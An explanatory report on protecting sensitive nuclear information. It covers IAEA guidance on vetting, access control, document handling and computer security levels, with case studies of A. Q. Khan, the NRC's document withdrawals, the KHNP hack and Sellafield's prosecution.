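The IAEA's guide *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* describes how an employer confirms an applicant's identity, then verifies their work history and qualifications, for example by contacting former employers and universities. A trustworthiness assessment looks for reasons why someone might do harm or give in to pressure, such as debts, addiction, a grievance or an ideology of concern. It can draw on criminal, financial and medical records, references and social media, although national law may restrict their use.

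Checks become stricter as the classification level rises. The insider guide also makes them stricter for people with more access and authority, so a network administrator should face more frequent and thorough checks than someone in human resources. This is sensible because an administrator may be able to open thousands of documents intended for other people.

Employers should repeat the assessment after hiring someone, since a debt or a grievance can develop later. If the result changes, the employer can reduce the person's access until the next assessment. Colleagues may be more willing to report a worry about a friend if the report is likely to lead to a few months of reduced access rather than dismissal.

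Staff may also sign a *non-disclosure agreement* with their employer or the competent authority, promising not to reveal what they learn. The 2015 guide says the process "should" include one. The draft weakens this to "could", but adds that employers should reinforce the obligations when people leave. An agreement makes it harder for people to claim they didn't know the rules, though it can't stop them from talking.

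### From "need to hold" to least privilege

Under the "need to hold" rule in the 2015 guide, people may physically possess only the information assets they need to work effectively. For example, an engineer might need to know what a drawing of an alarm system shows without needing a copy, so she could read it in the records room.

The IAEA's draft replaces this rule with least privilege, which suits a plant that keeps its drawings on a server. There, physical possession matters less than whether someone can open, edit, copy or delete a file, or give other people access.

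Both of the draft's principles, need to know and need to hold, apply to machines as well as people. In 2015, need to know already covered "processes and systems", but need to hold covered only individuals. A program that schedules repairs, for example, needs technicians' availability and the due date of each job, but not the descriptions of broken cameras. If it can read the whole repair database, an attacker who takes control of it can too.

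Least privilege can replace need to hold only if whoever sets the permissions treats printing a document or taking it home as a privilege separate from reading it. The old rule made this distinction harder to overlook, so they may now miss it.

### From request to revocation

Under the IAEA's draft, each organisation should control why, when, how and to what extent people and machines get access. The organisation chooses who approves requests. At the invented plant, the request from the technician on loan might go as follows.

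His manager describes the repair and lists the drawings it requires, and the security office confirms his clearance. The head of alarm systems then decides, because she is the *information owner*, the person accountable for the security arrangements for particular information. She lets him read, but not edit, the drawings for the north fence for the three weeks the repair should take. She could also limit his access to his own shifts, as the insider guide suggests. The plant's rules should specify who can grant access and who supervises those people. Otherwise, the head of alarm systems could approve her own requests without anyone noticing.

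The plant records the decision so that an auditor can trace who approved what and when. It also logs each time someone opens the drawings or tries to, and protects the log against alteration. The draft calls for independent systems that raise an alert about unusual transfers, such as a very large download or one at an unexpected hour. If the technician copies 300 drawings at two in the morning, someone should ask him about it the same day.

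A paper published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, criticises the country's counter-terrorism agency and police because nobody monitored how staff handled state secrets.

For actions that could do the most damage, the plant can use the *two-person rule*, which splits a critical function into two parts that need separate authorisations. For instance, the technician could request an export of the complete set of alarm drawings, but the files would leave the server only if the information owner approved. This prevents a dishonest person from acting alone, but it fails if the second person is an accomplice or approves every request without checking it.

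The technician's access ends with the repair, even if he stays at the plant. If he then moves to a job in the turbine hall, the plant should remove his old permissions as well as grant new ones. The removal is easy to forget because nobody complains about having too much access, and long-serving staff can end up with permissions from every job they have held. The 2015 guide recommends periodic reviews of access rights, which should catch some of these leftover permissions.

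When someone leaves the plant altogether, the plant cancels their accounts and entry pass and changes any passwords, door codes and encryption keys they knew, but it can't make them forget where the alarm cables run.

### When withholding information causes harm

All of these controls make information harder to get, including for people who could use it to prevent an accident. The IAEA acknowledges in its draft that withholding design information for security reasons can lead to engineering and operating problems.

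Suppose a plant fits a steel grille inside a ventilation duct to keep intruders out, and classifies the drawing as Secret. The duct leads to a room containing electronics for the reactor's safety systems. A ventilation engineer later chooses a new fan for that room. She has no access to the drawing, so her calculation assumes that the duct is unobstructed. The fan moves less air than she expects, and on a hot day the electronics overheat and fail, even though everyone has followed the access rules and no attacker was involved.

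Secrecy can also harm security. According to the 2015 guide, failing to share information sometimes weakens the planning and design of security measures. The draft adds that promptly warning others during a security incident might increase the risk of a leak but reduce the risk of something worse.

In general, the draft advises organisations to assess who needs access, take safety into account, and balance the risks through their management system. Its closest thing to a rule is the advice to give people responsible for design and safe operation all sensitive information relevant to their jobs, provided that this makes a nuclear security event less likely.

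The grille case doesn't meet that condition, because telling the engineer would prevent an equipment failure but wouldn't make an attack less likely, and might make one very slightly more likely. Read literally, the rule doesn't entitle her to the information. The broader advice to consider safety supports telling her, but it doesn't specify how much safety benefit would justify how much extra risk of a leak.

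When protective measures conflict with safety, the IAEA's insider guide advises choosing the solution that minimises the overall risk to workers and the public while keeping security sufficient. This is a better test because it counts accidents and attacks together. However, it was written for measures that detect and delay insiders rather than for requests to read documents, and people will disagree about what is "sufficient".

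The draft mostly calls for balance, so a plant that wants a usable rule has to write its own. The plant could require that anyone responsible for a safety function receive whatever information could change their calculations, and that a senior safety manager agree to any refusal. The engineer wouldn't have to see the Secret drawing, because a figure for the duct's resistance to airflow would be enough. But she can't request that figure if she doesn't know about the grille, so whoever installs it would have to work out whom it affects and tell them. An access system based on requests doesn't prompt anyone to do this.

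### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan got access to secret centrifuge designs in the Netherlands in the 1970s without meeting all three conditions. From 1972 to 1975 he worked for FDO, a Dutch laboratory and contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment venture. The IAEA's current guidance mostly leaves such designs to secrecy and export law, but the access controls that failed in Khan's case are the same kind as those in the guidance.

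*Part 1* (2021), the first post in a series on Khan, summarises a British government file on the affair that contains two versions of his clearance. In one, he could work only on documents up to Restricted, but was asked to work on secret Urenco documents because of a misunderstanding. In the other, he had clearance for Secret, but a security officer did not inform the three governments' joint body, which had to approve anyone from a fourth country. The officer had to retire over this. In the first version, Khan's clearance was too low for what he read, while in the second it was high enough but he lacked the joint body's authorisation.

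The need-to-know rule offered little protection in either case. It limits people to the information their work requires, so it can't do much when a manager gives the work to the wrong person. Khan spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge, and he needed to read them only because someone had given him that task. Approval by the three governments would have been an independent check on that assignment.

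Khan was also able to take documents home, where his wife helped to translate them. Applying need to hold would have helped here, since he could have done the translation at the laboratory. At the Urenco site he spent several days in an area called the "brain box", and people saw him in the production facilities with a writing pad. The Dutch radio programme Argos (2005) quoted a secret 1979 government report that concluded Khan had been able to gather all of FDO's knowledge of centrifuge technology.

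Officials assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see information that would help a country develop nuclear weapons, although the clearance process had a different purpose. Pakistan may not even have counted as a proliferation risk at the time. The British file contains no evidence that Khan collected information for Pakistan between 1972 and 1974, but *Part 1* criticises the lack of a later review, which might have revealed a change in him after India's 1974 nuclear test. Vetting officers carrying out such a review might still have missed the change if they had asked only about debts and convictions.

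FDO's concerns about Khan came to light in 1975, and he lost his place on the centrifuge project. It later emerged that he had asked staff to photograph centrifuge drawings for him, and that staff had been offered trips to Pakistan. Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975 and kept asking Urenco's staff and contractors for more information, sometimes through intermediaries. He no longer had access to the documents, but he could still contact people who knew what was in them. He could also still travel to the Netherlands, because the seriousness of his actions did not become known until 1979.

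Hansard (1980), the record of the British parliament, includes a question to the prime minister about a four-year delay before Britain, a partner in Urenco, heard about Khan's activities. She replied that the Dutch inquiry had examined how far officials in the Netherlands had understood the significance of those activities.

The report of that inquiry, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), reached the Dutch parliament in 1980 in an adapted form. Ministries released the original only in December 2005. *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, from Kernenergie in Nederland's online history of Dutch nuclear energy, quotes the 1980 version. The working group could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it to a foreign power, but it considered it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through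 him and had saved considerable time in setting up a pilot enrichment plant.

The 1980 version is a poor guide to how much Khan learned, though. It did not mention the 4M, a very advanced centrifuge for its day, even though officials had reported in July 1979 that he had obtained parts of the technology. *Part 1* concludes more firmly that he passed secrets to Pakistan, but puts much of the blame on the Dutch rules that gave him access to them.

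In 1981 the Dutch authorities announced a criminal investigation of Khan, but they issued no arrest warrant because they could not have had him extradited. A court later convicted him in his absence, and an appeal court quashed the conviction on procedural grounds. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, Khan confessed in February 2004 to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993.

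## Marking, storing, sharing and destroying documents

The site security plan at the invented power station is labelled Secret. The label only protects the plan if people also store it properly, keep track of who has it and eventually dispose of it. The plan goes through all four stages of the life cycle in the IAEA's October 2025 draft, from creation to disposal.

### Creating the plan

The security manager collects guard numbers, alarm layouts and response times from several departments and writes them up in a document. She marks it Secret and puts the same label in the file's metadata, the background details that software can read, so that the email program can block it from being sent outside the plant. She then enters it in the plant's register of classified documents.

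A security plan can be one document or several. If it is a single file, alarm technicians who need one chapter also learn how many guards there are. Splitting the chapters into separate files avoids this, but someone has to keep them consistent, and guards with an outdated chapter might go to the wrong door.

The manager's notes contain much the same secrets as the finished plan, and she probably wrote them before anyone thought about labelling. This stage has failed if a version turns up that isn't in the register, such as an early draft in an old email.

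### Storing and sending it

Processing includes storage and transmission. The plant keeps the paper copy of the plan in a safe and encrypts the digital copy, which has much the same effect. It has to decide how many people get the combination and the key. If too few people have them, the night commander may be unable to open the plan during an alarm, a problem that is better discovered in an exercise. Sharing them too widely may leave nobody able to explain an entry in the safe's log.

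The IAEA suggests encrypting documents sent electronically, using secure containers to carry them in public, and holding briefings in soundproof rooms. An eavesdropper can record an encrypted message and wait years for a way to read it, so the plant might require encryption that is likely to stay secure for a minimum period. That period would depend on the information, because the guard numbers in the plan may change next year, but the position of the walls could be sensitive for as long as the plant stands. Quantum computers could break some common encryption methods, which makes it hard to predict how long those methods will stay secure.

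Some information is sensitive only briefly, and full protection would hinder the work. For a shipment on the road, the IAEA allows code words over an open channel if stronger measures aren't feasible or proportionate. For example, a driver could report that "the parcel is at my aunt's" when he reaches the second stop. Anyone who hears this on three trips could work out what it means, so code words are a poor choice for information that stays sensitive for long.

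### Why counting copies no longer works

A plant that used only paper could number five copies of the plan, record who held each one and restrict the use of the photocopier. A missing copy was a clear sign of trouble. If the plan is a digital file, a laptop may save a copy when someone opens an attachment, and the nightly backup makes another, so the register may still list five copies when there are forty.

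The IAEA therefore wants controls built into the system that manages the files. Staff can use the existing permissions and logs to look for exports of the plan that don't match anyone's work, rather than for a missing paper copy. The plant still has to decide how much use to allow outside the system. Guards may want the plan on their tablets in case the network fails, but each tablet then holds another copy to protect.

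This improves on counting, but the system doesn't record someone photographing a screen. If the plan leaks, recovering the file is not enough. StJohn-Green points out that the older approach gives little guidance on what a copied document means for a site's security. Under the draft, the plant's response plan should also cover ways to reduce the consequences, which might mean changing patrol times and alarm codes.

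### Sharing it with contractors and other states

The firm that maintains the alarms needs the alarm chapter. The plant can share it under a contract with a non-disclosure agreement, but stays responsible for making sure the firm protects it. According to the IAEA's 2015 guide, a contractor's procedures should at least meet the organisation's own requirements. Under the draft, the protection should be "broadly equivalent", but the measures don't have to be identical.

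The newer wording suits a firm with eight employees, which could keep the chapter in a good safe instead of building a guarded records room. But the firm and the plant may disagree about what counts as broadly equivalent, so the contract should list the measures. The IAEA also expects the firm to run its own information security system and name a contact person, and the contract should allow the plant or the regulator to inspect the firm's premises regularly. If the contact person can't tell an inspector who has read the chapter, the plant should probably withhold new versions until that person can.

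If the firm is abroad, the plant's government may be unable to punish a breach. States can sign agreements to protect each other's information that set out the measures for each classification level. The levels don't always match. Britain no longer uses Confidential, for instance, so an agreement with Britain has to specify how staff there should treat a document with that label. Agreements should also cover freedom of information law, because a journalist in the receiving country may be entitled to request a document that nobody could request in the country that sent it. Even with an agreement, the plant's government may need to rely more heavily on the operator's contract and inspections.

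### Answering the public

Many countries let people request information that public authorities hold, with exemptions for subjects such as defence and security systems. In several, a classification label doesn't automatically exempt a document, so officials would have to show that an exemption covers a security plan. Environmental laws may also require certain facts to be published. The 2015 guide advises states to ensure that such laws allow exemptions for security. The draft asks them only to determine when the laws can allow these exemptions, which leaves a state more room to favour disclosure.

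Staff also publish information on their own initiative. The IAEA recommends reviewing conference talks, web posts and technical specifications before they are released. For example, an engineer's talk about new cameras may be harmless except for one photograph of a control room screen that shows which part of the fence the cameras don't cover. The reviewer can remove the photograph and let the talk go ahead.

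Requests are harder to judge when someone splits them up. Suppose an attacker wants to know how many guards work at night, which the plant would refuse to disclose. He asks the catering department how many night meals it served to guards last year, and it tells him 2,190. The personnel office confirms that each guard gets one meal per shift. The press office says the plant has the same number of guards every night of the year. He divides 2,190 by 365 and gets six guards a night.

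According to the IAEA, sending several requests to different people or units is a common way of getting information improperly. It advises organisations to handle requests through a single central office, where possible, and to judge them all by the same criteria. If an attacker sent three questions about night guards, someone in that office could notice the shared topic, provided the office keeps a record of its earlier answers. Searching the record by topic would work better than searching by name, since the attacker could use three names. The attacker may also telephone the canteen, so the catering staff need to know to pass such questions on.

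### Archiving and destroying it

A year later the plant adopts a new security plan and must decide whether to archive or destroy the old one. The IAEA advises keeping sensitive information only as long as necessary, while preserving enough for the state's public record. Nuclear accounting records, historical designs and records covered by treaties may need to be archived. If the operator closes down, a state authority should take custody of the archive and keep controlling access to it.

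The plant decides to keep one copy for an unfinished investigation and destroy the rest. Destruction has to make the information unrecoverable for as long as it remains sensitive, so tearing up the paper or moving the file to the recycle bin isn't enough. One option is to delete the encryption key, which leaves the file in place but unreadable. For a plan that shows permanent walls, experts would have to judge that nobody could break the encryption for decades. The backups need the same treatment, because restoring one could bring back the old plan.

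### The American regulator's withdrawal of documents

A plant can destroy only the copies it can find, which seriously limits what it can do about information it has already published. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced this problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It had long operated openly so that people could take part in its decisions. *Documents of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2002), an NRC presentation to librarians, estimated that the agency had made some 2.5 million documents public over more than 25 years.

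On 11 October 2001 the NRC shut down its whole website to look for information that might help terrorists. The site came back about a week later, though part of its content was still under review. The NRC (2004) later said it had removed more than 1,000 documents. Its chairman, Meserve (2001), noted that the public could still read more than 125,000 documents in ADAMS, the agency's online library.

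NRC staff proposed criteria for withholding information in April 2002, in a memo that the NRC (2006) later sent to Congress. Under these criteria, staff would withhold information only if it offered an attacker a "clear and significant benefit", as a drawing of where safety equipment is located might. If they were unsure whether the benefits of withholding something outweighed the drawbacks, they would release it. The agency had already restored public access to inspection findings and the locations of licensed facilities because of strong public interest.

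The agency became stricter in 2004, after CNN and NBC News reported on material in ADAMS. Route Fifty's *NRC yanks online docket amid terror concerns* (2004) mentions these reports. On 25 October the agency closed the entire library. It now said it would withhold anything that "could be useful" to a terrorist. This is a much broader test, since almost any accurate description of a reactor could be of some use.

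The NRC restored documents in stages, starting with papers on a possible nuclear waste repository on 4 November. It had restored a large number of reactor documents by 7 December, and at the end of that month it brought back papers on two planned uranium enrichment plants, some with the sensitive passages removed. The NRC also restricted access to its registry of sealed radioactive sources and devices.

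### Objections to the closures

Critics mostly accepted that some documents had to be removed. In 2001 Michael Mariotte of the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a campaign group, told Meserve that he did not object to the existing rules on secret security information, but did object to the NRC screening everything else by criteria it would not disclose. The consumer group Public Citizen complained in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Indiscriminately Denies Citizens Information* that the closure hid even harmless information about public hearings.

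The most detailed criticism came from Lochbaum (2004), in *Unbelievable, Unfair, Unwarranted, Unacceptable NRC Action*, a letter he wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists. He pointed out that the NRC had let 103 reactors keep running while it looked for weaknesses in their security, and even after it found some. If the risk of an attack was low enough for that, he argued, the library could stay open while its contents were reviewed. The comparison isn't exact, because shutting down reactors would have cost far more than closing a library, but it makes the complete closure look hard to justify.

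Lochbaum also wanted the NRC to suspend non-essential licensing until the library reopened, because people could not challenge a proposal without the relevant papers. The NRC did not restore public access to the papers on 102 proposed changes to reactor licences until 8 November. In an earlier case about the Catawba plant, a colleague of Lochbaum's had learned from a letter in ADAMS that the applicant had revised its security plan without telling the opposing side, although the rules required it to.

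His group had a record of reporting sensitive documents it found in ADAMS, and the NRC usually agreed to remove them. Closing the library kept out the group as well as any attackers, so the agency lost some free help with its review.

### Whether published documents can be recalled

The NRC could take documents off its own website, but it had given away or sold many other copies. Until 1999 it paid more than 80 local libraries to keep collections of its papers, and most kept the collections after the payments stopped. According to the NRC's *Executive Team (ET) Questions*, a set of staff answers about withdrawing documents, 72 libraries in 34 states had the agency's microfiche, and 28 of them owned their collections and had no formal relationship with the agency. At least two companies had also bought the microfiche.

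The other 44 libraries belonged to a federal programme under which the documents remain government property. The Government Publishing Office can require these libraries to return or destroy a publication, under the procedure in its *Recall of Depository Material*. It used this power in October 2001, when it asked them to destroy a CD-ROM about public water supplies, according to *News Release 02-04* (2002). The NRC told librarians in 2002 that it might recall some documents too, but a recall would not have reached the 28 libraries outside the programme or the private buyers.

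In the end the NRC left the collections where they were. One employee removed the collection from the public library in Pottstown, near Pennsylvania's Limerick plant, but the agency promptly returned it because removing it was against policy. In 2006 Congressman Bart Gordon asked why libraries could keep documents that the NRC considered too sensitive for its website. The NRC replied that the papers were old, that plants had since improved their security, and that retrieving the papers would not be worth the cost. It also admitted that the papers were effectively out of its control.

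That last reason probably best explains the difference in treatment, since a page is as useful to an attacker on microfiche as on a screen. Taking down the online copy only meant that an attacker would have to visit the library to see it. The improvements to the plants did more to reduce the danger because they could make an old description wrong in every copy, though they could not do this for every document.

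## Protecting the computer systems that hold or use sensitive information

The computers at the invented power station store documents, open doors and raise alarms, and they can shut down the reactor. An attacker who gets into one may therefore be able to do harm without stealing any information.

The IAEA's *Computer Security for Nuclear Security* (NSS 42-G, 2021) gives general advice on protecting computer systems in every area of nuclear security, including lost and stolen material. The agency's *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (NSS 17-T, Rev. 1, 2021) gives more detail on individual sites and includes an example based on a nuclear power plant. Under the method in both guides, a plant works out what its computers are for, decides how much protection each one needs, separates them accordingly and tests the result.

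### Listing functions and judging consequences

The plant first lists its functions, such as shutting down the reactor or controlling who enters the site, and then identifies the computers that perform them. If staff began instead with an inventory of the plant's own computers, they might miss a function that relies on a supplier's computer or an outside power supply.

Next, the plant judges what would happen if an attacker compromised each function. In the IAEA's ranking, the worst outcome is that the system could be doing anything and nobody has noticed. Next comes strange behaviour that staff can see, then outright failure, and finally a system that keeps working properly despite the attack. Hidden tampering is worse than failure because staff know not to rely on a blank screen but may act on a false reading.

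One system can also serve both safety and security. A radiation detector that protects workers may also detect someone stealing nuclear material. If it failed, the danger to workers might be small but the harm to security much greater, so the plant should base the detector's protection on the more serious consequence. Alternatively, it could install a separate detector for each purpose.

No method of putting numbers on security risks is internationally accepted, so these judgments are usually expressed in words such as "high" and "low". The IAEA advises plants to assume that an attack is certain, with a likelihood of 1, for the worst outcomes, which are the theft of nuclear material and sabotage that releases an unacceptable amount of radiation. This prevents a manager from leaving a reactor exposed because an attack seems improbable.

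### Assigning a level

Each function then gets a *computer security level*, which is a set of requirements for whatever system performs it. A plant can choose how many levels to have. The IAEA's example has five, of which level 1 is the strictest. (The research organisation RAND numbers its levels for AI model weights the other way round.) The level depends on what an attack on the system could do:

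- At level 1, it could expose people outside the site to radiation.
- At level 2, it could weaken emergency management, safety in normal operation, the main nuclear process or the plant's physical protection.
- At level 3, it would not affect safety or physical protection but could have other major effects, for example on power generation.
- At level 4, it could affect the plant's performance only in the longer term.
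- At level 5, it would have none of these effects.

Engineers already sort equipment into safety classes, which they can use as a starting point for assigning security levels. But safety classes mainly address accidents and equipment failures. A door controller may have no safety class and still need a strict security level, because an attacker who could open every door would get past much of the site's physical protection.

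### Grouping systems into zones

A *zone* is a group of systems that have the same level and a shared boundary. Two zones can have the same level without being connected. For example, a plant with two independent systems for shutting down the reactor would give both level 1 but could put them in separate zones, so that malicious software in one could not spread directly to the other.

Everything in a zone gets the security level that the zone's most important function requires. If the canteen's till were in the same zone as the door controllers, the plant would have to protect the till as strictly as the controllers.

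Computers in the same zone trust one another. The IAEA warns that no security measure can effectively monitor traffic between them or protect it against an attack, so an intruder who takes over one machine may be able to reach the rest. Smaller zones limit the damage but need more connections between zones, and the plant has to guard each connection. It may have to redraw the zones several times before it finds a workable compromise.

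### Controlling traffic, choosing measures and testing

The IAEA advises plants to allow only essential connections between zones, and only between zones at the same or neighbouring security levels. The system on the stricter side should start the exchange. Traffic should pass through a few defined entry points, where equipment can check its contents and, for instance, reject a temperature reading outside the possible range. Memory sticks and laptops brought into a zone also count as connections, even if they are plugged in only briefly.

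The plant then chooses measures that meet each level's requirements. They can be technical (a firewall), physical (a locked cabinet) or administrative (a rule that two people must approve a change). Neighbouring layers of defence should use different kinds of protection. If the plant used the same firewall for two layers, an attacker who found a flaw in one could get through both.

Finally, the plant tests whether these defences work. Staff can map the routes an attacker might take, talk through an attack in a tabletop exercise or hire specialists to try to break in. The IAEA wants the people who check the defences to be independent of those who set the requirements and those who carry them out. It also says that the attack scenarios used for testing cannot be the same set used to develop the requirements. For example, a plant that planned its defences around infected memory sticks could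 also test them against a bribed technician, because the defences presumably already cover memory sticks.

### Four systems at the invented plant

The table applies the IAEA's example to four systems. The IAEA itself assigns level 1 to a reactor protection system, which shuts down the reactor if conditions become dangerous. The other levels are one interpretation of the IAEA's criteria.

| System | Level | Permitted data flows | Main measures |
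|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection | 1 | Readings can leave through a one-way gateway; no network data can enter | Equipment in a vital area, two-person rule, as few authorised staff as possible, no remote maintenance |
| Physical access control | 2 | Data can go out to level 3; only acknowledgements and controlled signals can come back | Strict control of access to the equipment, separate roles for users and administrators, no remote maintenance |
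| Document server | 3 | Documents can come in from less strict systems but not go back out to them | Need-to-know permissions, monitored logs, a guarded gateway, no internet access |
| Office email | 5 | Internet access with protection; no connection to levels 1 to 3 | Protection against malicious software, control over outside devices, changes by approved users only |

The access control system belongs at level 2 because an attack on it could weaken physical protection. Almost nothing may enter level 2 over the network, so when someone leaves their job at the plant, the ordinary office computer that records the departure can't send the change to the access control system. A security officer might have to cancel the person's pass by hand. The plant then needs a reliable way to notify the officer, or the pass could keep working after the person has left.

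The document server is the hardest of the four to assign to a level. The five criteria above cover only whether an attacker could alter a system or stop it from working. Stealing the site security plan does neither, so the criteria, read literally, could put the server at level 5. Elsewhere in the same guide, the IAEA puts the management of maintenance documents at level 4, but it expects computers that hold sensitive information to be at levels 1 to 3. A server that stores the security plan should therefore be at level 3 or stricter.

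The IAEA guide is similarly inconsistent about office computers, which it puts at level 5 in one part and level 4 in another. Level 4 requirements rule out internet access, so a plant that wants to email its suppliers has to use level 5.

### One-way gateways

A *data diode* is a gateway that physically lets data travel in only one direction. A common design has a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other. The sensor can't emit light, so no data can come back through the device even if an attacker controls the computers on both sides.

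A firewall is more flexible than a data diode but gives less certain protection, because an attacker can exploit the rules that determine which messages it lets through. In one of the IAEA's example scenarios, a facility that makes nuclear isotopes publishes production figures through a server connected to the internet. Its firewall lets only that server communicate with the main database inside. An attacker takes over the server, connects to the database through the route the firewall permits, and then seizes the control systems on the same network. A data diode would still let the database send out its figures but would prevent the attacker from getting in by that route.

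A disadvantage is that the sender cannot confirm that a message has arrived. Much ordinary network software waits for acknowledgements, so the IAEA allows them at level 2. At level 1, engineers need software that works without them, perhaps by sending each reading several times.

Operators in the control room also need to see what the reactor protection system is doing. The IAEA suggests leaving the system in its vital area and sending its readings through a diode to a separate display, which can be at level 2. This works only if the protection system can function without outside information. Operators also have to send commands to raise or lower the reactor's power, so the equipment that receives those commands can't be behind a diode. The IAEA suggests isolating the whole command network from levels 3 to 5 and physically protecting any cables that run through less secure areas.

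A one-way gateway, such as a data diode, has to point in the opposite direction when it protects secrets instead of a reactor protection system. The reactor protection system sends data out and lets nothing in, because the main danger is interference. The document server can receive documents but cannot send any to less strictly protected systems, because the main danger is a leak.

### Why isolation makes updates harder

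Suppose the manufacturer of the reactor protection system finds a flaw and releases an update. The plant can't download it to the system directly, and the manufacturer can't install it remotely, so someone has to carry it in.

In another IAEA scenario, an engineer downloads an update at home on a laptop, which picks up malicious software while online without his knowledge. Company policy doesn't allow the laptop into the plant, so he copies the update to a memory stick. The malicious software copies itself to the stick too, spreads through the plant's control systems and forces a shutdown. The engineer followed the rule about laptops, but nobody had considered that a memory stick could carry an infection.

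Scanning a USB stick before use helps, but the IAEA warns that scanning stations may be unsuitable for levels 1 and 2. A scanner that looks only for known malware will miss anything new. If a supplier's technician brings a laptop, the plant should treat it as potentially malicious until someone has assessed it. At level 1, staff must also approve each storage device individually and follow strict procedures for every change.

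All this takes time, during which the known flaw remains. An isolated system can reasonably wait longer for an update than an email server, because fewer attackers can reach the flaw. But the safety of waiting depends on how well the system is isolated, and even an isolated system usually needs some outside data occasionally.

### Why classification and computer security levels differ

At the invented plant, the Secret security plan is on a level 3 computer. The reactor protection system is at the stricter level 1, even though many of its readings may not need a classification. This is because a document's classification depends mostly on the harm from disclosure, while the strictest computer levels are for systems that an attacker could use to cause a release of radiation.

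A pressure reading, for example, matters most during the brief period when a controller acts on it. Like the calibration table, it needs protection against tampering more than it needs secrecy.

However, a control system's administrator passwords and source code may need strong protection against disclosure, because they would help an attacker take over the system. The plant should also treat its list of important computers as sensitive, because the list would show an attacker where to start.

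Staff therefore can't work out one level from the other. If they used a document's label to decide how to protect a computer, they might leave a control system exposed because it contains few secrets.

### The theft from Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power

In December 2014, a hacker claiming to be an anti-nuclear activist began publishing internal files from Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power (KHNP), which ran all of South Korea's nuclear power plants. The leaks included reactor blueprints, manuals and the personal information of 10,000 employees, according to *Revisiting the 2014 Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power Hack* (2024), an analysis published by 38 North, a website about North Korea. Power Magazine also lists valve drawings for the Kori 1 reactor's cooling system and an internal phone book.

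The Korea Herald reported that the hacker posted data five times that month and threatened to destroy the plants unless they were shut down. In March 2015 the hacker posted more files, including some about the country's newer APR1400 reactor, and demanded money.

On 17 March 2015, prosecutors in Seoul blamed North Korea for the December 2014 hack of South Korea's nuclear operator. The Japan Times' *South Korea blames North Korea for December hack on nuclear operator* (2015) quotes their statement that the malicious code matched software used by North Korean hackers in its composition and working methods. According to Fox News' *South Korea points finger at North Korea for nuclear operator cyberattack*, the prosecutors also said the hackers had sent 5,986 phishing emails to 3,571 employees in four days. Investigators traced some of the activity to internet addresses in Shenyang, China. North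 Korea denied responsibility, as The Korea Herald later reported. The published evidence supports the accusation but doesn't prove it, because hackers can copy each other's code and use computers in other countries.

The attack did not directly affect the plants' control systems, according to 38 North. Softpedia's *North Korea Blamed for Cyber Attack on South Korean Nuclear Plant* (2015) reported KHNP's statement that the attackers had not reached classified information or disrupted any reactor. Investigators called the stolen data "far from critical" in a news report reposted on the Information Security News mailing list.

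Both KHNP and the government had reason to reassure the public, and unclassified information can still be harmful. A phone book and some technical drawings could help someone write a convincing email to an engineer. In one of the IAEA's scenarios, an attacker buys a plant's discarded computer and uses its files this way.

Hackers later stole about 720,000 files from one of KHNP's partner companies, around 110,000 of them related to KHNP's technology. The Korea Daily's *North Korean hackers breach South Korean nuclear power partner, leak sensitive data* reports that the hackers had obtained the password to the top administrator account of the company's document system, which was installed in 2017 partly to prevent leaks. KHNP said that most of the files were about older plants and that the theft had no direct effect on nuclear safety.

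The IAEA suggests strict controls on administrators who connect to a level 3 system from another level. One such control is requiring a second form of identification as well as a password, which might stop someone who has only the password.

### The prosecution of Sellafield Ltd

Sellafield, in north-west England, holds more radioactive waste than any other nuclear facility in the world. On 2 October 2024 a London court fined its operator, Sellafield Ltd, £332,500 for poor computer security and ordered it to pay about £53,000 in costs.

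Sellafield Ltd had pleaded guilty to three offences committed between 2019 and 2023, according to *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024), a statement from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which brought the case. The company had failed to protect sensitive nuclear information adequately on its computer network. It had also failed to arrange annual security checks by an authorised tester, both for its ordinary computers and for its *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment.

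All three offences were breaches of the company's own security plan, which the regulator had approved. The case therefore did not depend on proof that an attacker had got in. Two of the offences concerned missing tests, and without those tests the company could not be sure its other defences worked.

According to ONR, the failings had been known about for a considerable time, and the company did not respond effectively despite the regulator's interventions. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, also reports a finding that 75% of the company's servers were vulnerable to attack, but the regulator's statement does not include that figure.

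In 2023 an inspector noted that *ransomware*, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, could affect important work to reduce hazards at the site. Restoring normal computer operations might then take up to 18 months. The company had observed that a phishing attack or a malicious insider could cause the loss of key data.

These were warnings about possible attacks, and ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. That does not prove that nobody had, but it means the case is not evidence of a theft of nuclear secrets or an attack on the site's equipment.

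Sellafield Ltd said it took computer security "extremely seriously" and had already made significant improvements, according to the BBC's *Sellafield fined for cyber security breaches*. The regulator, ONR, had placed the company under its closest level of attention for computer security in 2021/22. ONR later moved it down one level after seeing better management and evidence of sustained progress, but said more work was needed before a return to routine oversight (ONR, 2025).

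### Cloud computing and AI in the next revision

The IAEA says little about cloud computing in its current guide for nuclear facilities. It accepts that some systems may be in the cloud, and gives a cloud service as an example of a level 5 zone whose physical boundary might be loosely defined. Level 1 needs strict physical and network boundaries, which a plant would find very hard to achieve with a rented server in someone else's building.

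More detailed advice may come from the revision of the IAEA's *Computer Security of Instrumentation and Control Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (NSS 33-T), a 2018 guide to protecting the computers that measure and control a plant's equipment. In a November 2025 planning paper, the IAEA acknowledges that the guide does not cover newer technologies such as cloud computing and AI. The revision will examine how introducing these two technologies, wireless equipment and remote operation affects security.

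The planning paper lists these topics but gives no advice on them yet. GRS's *NST076*, a status page for the revision, still showed it at Step 4 in April 2026, when the agency informs its safety standards commission of the plan before drafting begins. States are due to comment on a draft in the second half of 2027, and the agency aims to publish the revision in the first half of 2029.

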